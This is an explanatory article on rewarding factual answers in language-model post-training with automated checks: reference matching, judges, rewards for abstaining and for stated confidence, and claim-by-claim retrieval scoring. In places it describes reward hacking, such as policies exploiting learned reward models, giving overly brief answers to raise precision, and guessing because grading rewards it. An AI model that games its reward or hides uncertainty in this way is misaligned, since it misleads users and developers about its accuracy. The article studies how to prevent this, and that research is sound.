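# Automated checks in place of human ratings as the reward for factual answers

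## What it means to reward an answer with a check instead of a rating

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it also makes up names and facts that sound right. A later phase, post-training, teaches it to answer questions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers. Each answer gets a number, called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely.

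The reward can come from people, who compare answers and state which they prefer, or from an automatic check, which gives a reward only when an answer passes. A check is appealing for factual questions because people can like a fluent answer that is false. But a program has no direct access to facts such as a cellist's birthplace or the date of a treaty, so it compares the answer with some stand-in for the fact, and the policy learns to produce answers that pass this comparison.

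Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop in three steps: sample several answers to each of several questions, update the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" The software draws each word at random from the probabilities that the model assigns, so repeated runs can give different answers. Suppose four runs give Paris, New York, New York and Boston, of which Paris is correct. Each answer gets a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the better-rewarded answers slightly more probable and the words of the others slightly less.

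Training then repeats this process over many more batches. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or more than five million answers in total.

### Two sources of reward

No team of raters could score five million answers as they appear, so preference-based training uses a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict what raters would choose. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that people find it much easier to pick the best of several answers than to write a good one, and a model that has learned to pick can do this in their place.

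*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model that gives any answer a single score. The difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a person would prefer the first answer, so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. They then trained the policy against those scores.

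Truthfulness is one of several criteria in a score based on human ratings. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When the criteria conflicted, the researchers prioritized helpfulness in the training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the learned reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. For school mathematics problems, the function extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the stored solution. The paper calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checker is any automatic procedure that decides whether an answer earns the reward, though papers usually call it a "verifier".

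Lambert, who took part in that work, illustrates the difference with two prompts. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single correct version, so a scorer has to judge its clarity and completeness. The sum of the primes below 20 is 77, which one line of code can check. He also recalls that the method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The team chose "verifiable" because a program can pass its tests, or a text can satisfy an instruction, without there being a single true answer to match. "Verifiable" seems the better word for factual questions too, because it implies only that an answer can be checked and leaves open what passing the check proves.

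Cost is a large part of the motive for replacing human ratings with automated checks. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for one machine-written biography, and 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Another motive is to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at the task. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them this way in long runs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, warn against trusting automated checks too much. A checker that matches strings can reject "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2".

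### From rewards to an update

The most common algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. If m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation, an answer with reward r has the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

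A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the Yo-Yo Ma group, a checker that has the right answer gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Paris therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Every word in an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not it affected the answer's correctness.

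Some consequences follow from the formula alone. A reward of 10 in place of 1 would change nothing, because the division cancels the scale. A rare success counts for more than a common one: had three of the four answers been right, each would have earned only 0.58. And if all four had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the group would teach nothing, so a check cannot reinforce a fact that the policy never happens to produce. (A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which would give 0.75 and −0.25 here.)

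The formula also has no term for whether an answer is true. If the checker had accepted only Boston, Boston would have received the 1.73. More generally, Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers (false positives).

Most versions of the loop add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. With a coefficient of 0.1, one of the values Tulu 3 tested, the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward for an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is reliable, and to stop it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

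Researchers have not settled how strongly to penalize a policy for drifting from the comparison model. In the Tulu 3 experiments, a weaker penalty let the policy drift further, and the average score across the team's benchmarks usually fell. DeepSeek-AI used a penalty coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the comparison model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Two newer recipes for mathematics, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drop the penalty, and *AgentMath* does so to encourage exploration. The case for keeping the penalty is stronger for factual answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) relies on it to preserve correct answers the model could already give.

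Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model. It needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same objective of reward minus KL penalty.

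### Four checks on one answer

The Yo-Yo Ma question is simple enough to show how much depends on the choice of check.

A reference-answer check looks for a match between the model's answer and one stored with the question, such as "Paris". It treats whatever the dataset's makers wrote down as the truth and tests nothing else. A sample biography in Tian and colleagues' paper says Ma was "born in 1951 in Paris". The year should be 1955, but a checker that looks only for the birthplace would accept the sentence. The same checker might reject "the French capital", which is correct but worded differently.

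A check against retrieved documents would catch the wrong year. The checker fetches text about Ma, say his Wikipedia article, and checks whether it supports the answer. In the version that Tian and colleagues used, one model splits the answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and a second model compares each claim with the article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports, so the phrase about 1951 and Paris would get one half. Under the stricter rule of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the documents must support everything in the answer, so the same phrase would get zero. Both versions treat a claim as true if the retrieved text supports it, so they depend on finding the right text. Tian and colleagues concede that this limits their check in niche subjects, where good documents are scarce.

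*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model, acting as a judge, choose the better of two answers under a principle from a short written list, called a constitution. Its principles concerned harm, but one for factual questions might tell the judge to prefer the answer with fewer false statements. That principle would give the judge a standard but no facts about cellists. Unless it is also given a document, the judge has to treat what it learned in training about Ma's birthplace as the truth. A large judge may well have learned the right answer, but it may also share the policy's mistake.

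The option that needs the fewest resources is to ask the policy again. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each answer that matches the most common answer in the group and 0 to the rest. New York appeared twice, so the rewards for Paris, New York, New York and Boston are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1. Training then pushes the policy away from the correct answer. Tian and colleagues used a graded version. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers, grouped those that matched and used the largest group's share of the answers as the score. They justify this with earlier findings that a model's confidence tracks its chance of being right. Agreement is therefore a reasonable signal of correctness on average, but it is misleading where the policy is consistently wrong.

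*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists rewards for correctness, agreement and preference as design options, but they are not interchangeable as evidence that an answer is correct. Only the reference answer and the retrieved document bring in information from outside the models. A program or model usually has to process that information correctly, and both answer keys and encyclopedias can contain errors. The judge and the majority vote use only information already in the models. They can still be useful if the judge contains more knowledge than the policy, or if the policy can produce the right answer but does so unreliably.

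### Who judges, and which algorithm learns

These checks developed over about four years. Lambert traces language-model training on answer correctness back to 2022. In December of that year, Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices, but kept human labels for helpfulness. In 2023, Tian and colleagues used an automatic fact-checker to pick the better of two biographies and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. *FLAME* (2024) took a similar approach, comparing all 45 pairs among ten biographies of the same person. Tulu 3 introduced the term "verifiable rewards" in November 2024. Two months later, DeepSeek-R1 made these rewards famous when DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarded only for correct answers and proper format, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Extending these rewards to long factual answers took longer, because checking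 such answers is slow and no rule can do it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* followed in October 2025, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) ran GRPO on a claim-by-claim check after making it fast enough to use during training.

Who or what judges the answers is a separate choice from which algorithm turns the judgments into updates. The algorithm can be DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, or online reinforcement learning, which keeps sampling from the current policy. GRPO is one online algorithm, and PPO, which the InstructGPT and Tulu 3 teams used, is an older one. Ratings and checks have each been used with both DPO and online reinforcement learning.

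| Source of the judgment | DPO on fixed pairs | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| People | Rafailov and colleagues | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Checker | Tian and colleagues; *FLAME*; Chen and colleagues | *Tulu 3*; DeepSeek-AI; Chen and colleagues |

A reward model may learn from a language model's judgments instead of human ratings. In a later stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, DeepSeek-AI used a reward model for helpfulness that had learned from 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.

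Studies often change both the judge and the algorithm at once, which makes it hard to attribute their results to either. When Tian and colleagues compared their models with Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with ordinary RLHF, both differed. Chen and colleagues come closer to a fair test by using the same claim checker for a DPO run and a GRPO run. But their GRPO reward also includes detail and relevance, while the answers in each DPO pair are matched only for length.

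There is some evidence that the algorithm matters by itself. *DeepSeekMath* trained a model on its own correct answers, once with samples from the initial model and once with samples from the model as it changed, using the same rule for correctness. Training on the fresh samples gave clearly better results on two mathematics benchmarks, with most of the gap opening late in training. The model had only 1.3 billion parameters and the work dates from 2024, so the size of the effect for factual answers today is unknown.

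*Tulu 3* instead held PPO fixed and varied the reward. On school mathematics, the check alone worked better than the check combined with a reward model's score. Training with the check started from a model already trained with DPO, so only the change from that starting point is due to the check. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on school mathematics rose from 84.3 to 87.6. None of the checks concerned facts, and scores on two tests of factual knowledge fell slightly, from 29.3 to 29.1 on PopQA and from 56.1 to 55.0 on TruthfulQA.

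## Short answers with a known reference: scoring right, wrong and "I don't know"

Tulu 3's mathematics check was simple because it only had to compare numbers. A question like "When was Franz Kafka born?" also has a short reference answer, but people write dates in many ways. A checker for such questions has to find the answer in the policy's output, put it into a standard form and compare it with the reference. Its developers also have to set the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", which together determine when a policy gains by guessing.

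### Matching an answer to its reference

A reasoning model can write thousands of words and mention several dates before giving one as its answer. Training prompts therefore tell the model to put its final answer between markers, and a program reads only the text between them. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) adds 1 to the reward when the output has the required format and subtracts 1 when it does not.

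The program then removes differences that don't affect correctness, such as capitals, punctuation and a leading "the". It can also rewrite dates in a single format, so that "July 3rd, 1883" and "3 July 1883" match. It cannot resolve "03/07/1883", which could be 3 July or 7 March depending on the country. Specifying the format in the prompt prevents this problem. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked for a birthday as "DD-MM".

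The policy's answer can be compared with the reference answer in several ways. String comparison accepts only identical text, and numeric comparison accepts numbers that are equal or nearly so. Symbolic comparison uses algebra software to recognize that 8/5 and 1.6 have the same value. A judge, which takes the most compute, reads the question and both answers and decides whether the answers mean the same thing.

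String comparison is enough for dates if the prompt specifies the format and precision. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether "1883" is right or incomplete. Names need a list of aliases, because no spelling rule connects Mark Twain with Samuel Clemens. Accepting any answer that contains the reference would pass "Washington Irving" for "Washington". For quantities, the program should convert the units and then compare the numbers with some tolerance, so that 1,500 m matches 1.5 km but not 1.5 miles. Symbolic comparison is rarely useful for facts, except for the occasional fraction or percentage.

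When a fact changes, its reference answer goes out of date, and no method of comparing answers can fix that. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o discard questions about changing facts before training, such as who is in charge of Libya "now". They also dropped questions with several right answers, such as what Werner Heisenberg discovered.

A language model judges free-text answers much more accurately than a rule-based program does. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 questions, each with one answer that human annotators marked right and one they marked wrong. Math-verify, a widely used rule-based program, correctly judged 83.6% of the numerical answers but only 8.6% of the free-text ones. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%, so strictness alone cannot explain the 8.6%. Presumably the program could not parse most of the text, and those cases counted as errors.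 GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, scored 95.8% on numerical answers and 90.0% on free text.

Those questions tested mathematics, logic and general reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to questions about birthplaces and treaties, but showing the judge a reference answer probably helps there too. Without the reference, the accuracy of one judge, Llama 4 Scout, fell from 90% to 74%. Very small models do badly even with the reference. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters got 61%.

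### When guessing pays

Suppose that a policy's best guess has probability p of being right. Write R, W and A for the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Guessing earns pR + (1 − p)W on average, and abstaining earns A, so guessing is the better choice when

$$pR + (1-p)W > A, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{A - W}{R - W}$$

The table applies this formula to five sets of rewards, for a question the policy has a 60% chance of answering correctly.

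| Right / wrong / abstain | Guess when p exceeds | Average reward for guessing at p = 0.6 | Reward for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0 | 0.6 | 0 | guess |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1/2 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 | guess |
| 2 / −1 / 1 | (1 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 2/3 | 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 1 | abstain |
| 1 / −3 / 0 | (0 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 3/4 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | 0 | abstain |
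| 1 / 0 / 1 | (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1 | 0.6 | 1 | abstain |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. They argue that such grading is a main reason why models still make things up after post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, to be given only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates.

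Kalai and colleagues write mostly about tests, which developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details. Their argument applies even more directly to training, where the same scoring rule becomes the reward. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better on average than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

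They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. In the formula above, A − W is then t/(1 − t) and R − W is 1 + t/(1 − t), or 1/(1 − t), so their ratio is t. The fourth row of the table shows t = 0.75, where the penalty is 3. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but 2 is the penalty for t = 2/3.) Stating the threshold lets a single model do well at every t by guessing more at low thresholds and less at high ones. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one threshold will guess too often or too rarely for another.

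The third row is the reward for answers in *KnowRL*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so shifting all three rewards by the same amount changes nothing. Subtracting 1 from each gives 1, −2 and 0, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 2/3, so the reward favours abstention less than it appears to.

Ren and colleagues' full reward favors guessing somewhat more, because it also includes the share of factual statements in the policy's reasoning that Wikipedia supports. If an attempt earns s from this term and a bare refusal earns nothing from it, the threshold for guessing drops to (2 − s)/3. If Wikipedia supports half of the statements, the threshold is 1/2, so the policy with a 60% chance of being right should guess.

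In the last row, abstaining earns as much as a correct answer. Even a policy that is 99% sure of its answer would score higher on average by abstaining, so the reward never favours answering. The policy keeps answering only because the KL penalty holds it close to the starting model, which does answer. A reward that depends only on the absence of errors, such as the all-or-nothing check in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, scores abstaining the same as a correct answer, because "I don't know" contains no error.

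### How a policy learns its own chances

The formula depends on p, but nobody has to estimate p during training. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, the mean reward of a GRPO group is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention therefore has a negative advantage when right answers outnumber wrong ones and a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In effect, training applies the threshold of 1/2 to the share of right answers among the group's non-abstaining answers.

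Under the three-valued reward, a group with a right answer can still encourage abstention. With one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.25, so the abstention's reward of 0 is above average. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained policies with these rewards in *TruthRL*, therefore go too far in saying that any group with at least one right answer discourages abstention. They are right about groups with no correct answer. If a group has one abstention and one wrong answer, a reward of −1 for both gives no training signal, while the three-valued reward gives the abstention an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1.

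On a new question there is no group to count, so the policy has to infer from the question and its own reasoning that the question is of a kind it tends to get wrong. The results below are mixed on whether small models can do this.

The matcher also affects whether guessing is worthwhile, because the reward depends on whether it accepts the answer. If it accepts no wrong answers but rejects a share f of the right ones, a guess with probability p of being right is accepted with probability p(1 − f). With rewards of 1 for an accepted answer, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p(1 − f) exceeds 1/2. At p = 0.6, the two are equal when the matcher rejects one right answer in six. If f is above 1/2, even a policy that is always right has a higher expected reward from answering "I don't know".

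Something like this happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their judge with a rule-based matcher. From the scores they report, the trained policy answered no questions correctly, got 3.6% wrong and abstained on the other 96.4%. With the judge, the same training produced correct answers to 56.6% of questions. A right-or-wrong reward would have hidden the problem, because the policy gains nothing by abstaining under that reward. False negatives therefore matter more once abstention is an option.

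### What the three-valued rewards changed

Wei and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on CRAG, a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents. They compared the reward of 1, −1 and 0 with one that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. Ren and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. The table gives their results for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For CRAG and the four-benchmark average, accuracy on attempted questions is the share of right answers divided by the share of questions attempted.

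| Model and test | Right, all questions | Right, attempted questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG with documents, before training | 48.8% | 52.9% | 7.7% |
| after right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 60.4% | 0.2% |
| after *TruthRL* reward | 56.6% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Llama, average of four benchmarks without documents, before training | 32.1% | 37.7% | 14.8% |
| after right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
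| after *TruthRL* reward | 31.0% | 60.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, SimpleQA, before training | 1.7% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| after *KnowRL* reward | 1.7% | 2.8% | 40.7% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and nearly eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Under the three-valued reward, the Llama policy lost a few right answers but avoided many more wrong ones. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the policy trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. This is good evidence that the abstaining policy had learned something about which questions it could not answer.

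The model had not learned more facts. Without documents, its accuracy on all questions was about a point lower than before training. The gain on CRAG with documents, from 48.8% to 56.6%, suggests that it got better at using the supplied text rather than at recalling facts.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which gives a direct test of the threshold formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
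|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises with the threshold, as it should. Raising the threshold from −0.5 to 0 reduces right answers by about one point and wrong answers by 7.5 points. The next increase reduces right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong answers, which is what a policy with that reward is trained to maximize. If a user valued each abstention at half a point, the policy from the last row would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

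The learning algorithm made a large difference too. Starting from the same Llama model, DPO on a fixed set of pairs left 43.7% of the CRAG answers wrong, compared with 19.4% for GRPO. Refreshing the pairs reduced DPO's share of wrong answers to 29.5% over three rounds, but a fourth round made the results worse.

The *KnowRL* results warrant more caution. Wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, which Ren and colleagues present as a large reduction in hallucination. But the rates work out at five right answers out of 300 both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from abstaining more. With a threshold anywhere near 2/3, a model that is right on fewer than 3% of its attempts should abstain on almost everything, yet this one still attempted 59% of the questions after training. Training can therefore stop well short of the behaviour the reward favours.

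Ren and colleagues' own ablations suggest that the reward for abstaining caused most of the increase in abstention. When they changed it from 1 to −1, abstention rose early in training, as the policy learned to avoid errors, then fell back to 20.3% as the policy learned to guess, which earned more reward. Removing the Wikipedia check on the reasoning had a much smaller effect, lowering abstention from 40.7% to 37.3%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) only partly reproduced the published results.

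A 2026 successor called FAITH makes the reward depend on an estimate of the policy's knowledge. It samples several answers to each training question, uses their agreement to estimate whether the policy has the knowledge, and writes that estimate into the prompt. The reward then takes one of four values from −2 to 2. This is sensible because abstaining only helps on questions the policy would get wrong. Wei and colleagues had tried a simpler version, in which abstaining earned 1 on questions the starting model had missed in all 256 samples. It lowered the overall score, perhaps because the estimate was fixed at the start while the policy kept changing.

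All these results come from small open models released in 2024 and 2025. A stronger model knows more of the answers, so with the same rewards it would have fewer questions to abstain on.

### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

An abstaining policy has one threshold, chosen before training, and different users may want different ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the policy to answer every question and to add a number q, its confidence that the answer is right. Their method is called RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

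$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. For an answer with chance p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is p. Substituting q = p gives an average reward of p², which rises with p, so the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the running example, the policy earns 0.36 on average if it states a confidence of 0.6, 0.2 if it states 1, and nothing if it states 0.

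With a logarithmic penalty, a model also earns the most for a given answer by reporting its true confidence, but it can earn more by giving a worse answer. An answer with an honest 60% confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026), as Wei and colleagues summarize it, uses only the logarithmic term, so it rewards honest confidence but not correct answers.

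Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. They checked answers by exact string match and used no KL penalty. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% with a right-or-wrong reward and 39.7% before training. The model answers every question, so its accuracy on attempted questions is also 62.1%.

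The gain was in calibration. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after RLCR. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 after RLCR. Accuracy on those datasets was 53.9% after right-or-wrong training and 56.2% after RLCR.

A policy can have a small gap even if its confidence doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a policy that was right 62% of the time and said "62%" after every answer would have no gap. A better measure of usefulness is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, that figure was 0.69 for RLCR and 0.50, the level of chance, for the policy with the right-or-wrong reward. Hiding RLCR's low-confidence answers would therefore remove errors, but it would also remove many right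 answers.

Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated policy will state falsehoods about things it does not know if it always answers. The objection is fair when readers see only the answer. When software can also read the policy's confidence, it can apply any confidence threshold after training, which is not possible with a policy that has a single built-in threshold.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

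Two other methods avoid matching altogether. One is VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The policy writes its reasoning and answer as usual. The software then replaces that answer with the reference answer and uses the probability that the policy would have written the reference answer after that reasoning as the reward.

If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree gives the same average reward as exact matching. When a policy writes the reference answer with probability 0.6, exact matching gives 1 six times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6, while VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. This makes the reward less noisy, and reading off a probability takes much less compute than running a judge.

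The equivalence also means that VeriFree creates the same incentives as the 1/0/0 rule. An "I don't know" earns nothing, so the policy has no reason to abstain. VeriFree also does not solve the problem of aliases. Suppose the reference is "Mark Twain" and the policy would write "Mark Twain" half the time and "Samuel Clemens" 40% of the time. The policy is right 90% of the time, but the reward is 0.5, and training pushes it towards the reference wording.

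VeriFree has an advantage over an ordinary match when every sample is wrong, because it also trains the policy directly on the reference answer. It weights this training in proportion to the answer's current probability, so an unlikely fact still becomes slightly more likely. Some earlier methods gave the reference answer full weight regardless of the reasoning before it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this trains the policy to contradict its own reasoning, for example by giving the reference answer of six after its reasoning ends with seven apples.

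*RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens (word pieces), while VeriFree in effect multiplies them. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63 and the product is 0.08. Averaging penalizes an unexpected phrasing less, but that may be a weakness for factual answers, because the unlikely token can be the one that holds the fact, such as the last digits of a year.

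Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only those whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%, against 65.9% for the same model trained with a judge and 59.8% before training. The two smaller models scored within half a point of the same models trained with a judge. So the probability can replace a judge for short answers without loss, at least on a test that gives no credit for abstaining.

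Longer answers are harder to score because the reference is only one of many texts that can be equally good. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, point out that both methods had been tested only on answers of about ten words. When they applied *RLPR*'s reward to open-ended instructions, it scored slightly below an ordinary preference-based reward model, with 27.5 against 28.8 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 36.7 against 37.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

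## Long answers checked claim by claim against retrieved documents

Unlike Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, his biography has no reference answer, because two good biographies might not share a single sentence. But a program can look up a biography's statements one at a time. Researchers first used this idea to measure the accuracy of long answers, and later to reward it.

As in Tian and colleagues' check, a language model extracts the claims, software finds text about each one in Wikipedia or on the web, and a judge labels the claim supported or unsupported. Factual precision is the share of claims that the text supports. The extraction step should keep only claims that can be looked up. The sentence "Born in Paris in 1955, Ma has won several Grammy Awards and makes the cello sing" contains three, about his birthplace, his birth year and his awards. The model should leave out the remark about making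 the cello sing because no document could confirm it, but early versions of the method would have kept it.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the method for biographies in *FActScore*. They checked claims smaller than a sentence because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, averaged over the questions the model did not decline. They argue that the truth of a statement should be judged against a source that readers trust, partly because sources can conflict. They used Wikipedia, and chose biographies because most statements in them are specific enough to check.

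The people who first checked the claims could mark one as irrelevant to the question. According to the published figures, an irrelevant claim lowered the score as much as an unsupported one. The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model label each claim only as true or false, so a true statement about the wrong subject earns full credit.

Giving ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia brought its estimate of precision much closer to the human one. When it judged the claims in InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it put their precision at 82.1%. With the passages, its estimate was 47.6%, compared with the 42.5% that people had found.

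SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in early 2024. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which opened the method to topics other than people, and added two steps after extraction. One rewrites vague references, so that "his film credits" becomes "Lanny Flaherty's film credits", and the other discards claims that don't bear on the question. These steps are slow. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that processing 100 claims in sequence with GPT-4 took 35 minutes, and that the relevance step also discarded claims worth checking.

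VeriScore, which Song and colleagues published in June 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. Each claim describes a single event or state, with any necessary details of time and place. The extracting model receives each sentence with the sentences around it, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims and needs no separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge up to ten results.

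The way claims are extracted from an answer determines how much each part of it counts. SAFE extracted four claims from one phrase about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A policy could therefore be rewarded several times for the same information. People who compared SAFE's lists of claims with VeriScore's mostly preferred VeriScore's.

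| Method | Text searched | What counts as a claim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, May 2023 | Wikipedia | every piece of information | precision |
| SAFE, early 2024 | Google results | every piece of information, rewritten to stand alone and filtered for relevance | precision combined with a count |
| VeriScore, June 2024 | Google results | only events and states that a source could confirm | precision combined with a count |

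VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. When annotators labelled 320 claims by hand, they found 55% supported, about 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. So when a claim is unsupported, the search has usually found too little evidence, and the claim may well be true. For example, the search was inconclusive on the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no result mentioned the stuffed tigers and the era together.

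The claims that passed tended to read like encyclopedia statements and to appear almost word for word in a search result. Claims about causes, or about the significance of someone's career, often failed because a reader would have to infer them from many documents. Used as a reward, VeriScore is therefore likely to favour plain, well-documented facts over explanations, even when the explanations are correct.

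### Why precision alone is a poor reward

An answer with one correct claim has a precision of 1, and so does an answer with fifty. The second is far harder to write. Suppose that an answer has T claims, of which F are supported, and the policy considers adding another claim with probability p of being supported. Expected precision rises only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{T}$$

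So adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already there. Once every claim is right, adding one that might be wrong lowers expected precision. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so a policy that maximizes precision should give the facts it is most likely to get right and stop. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common failure in its experiments, where policies avoided errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers.

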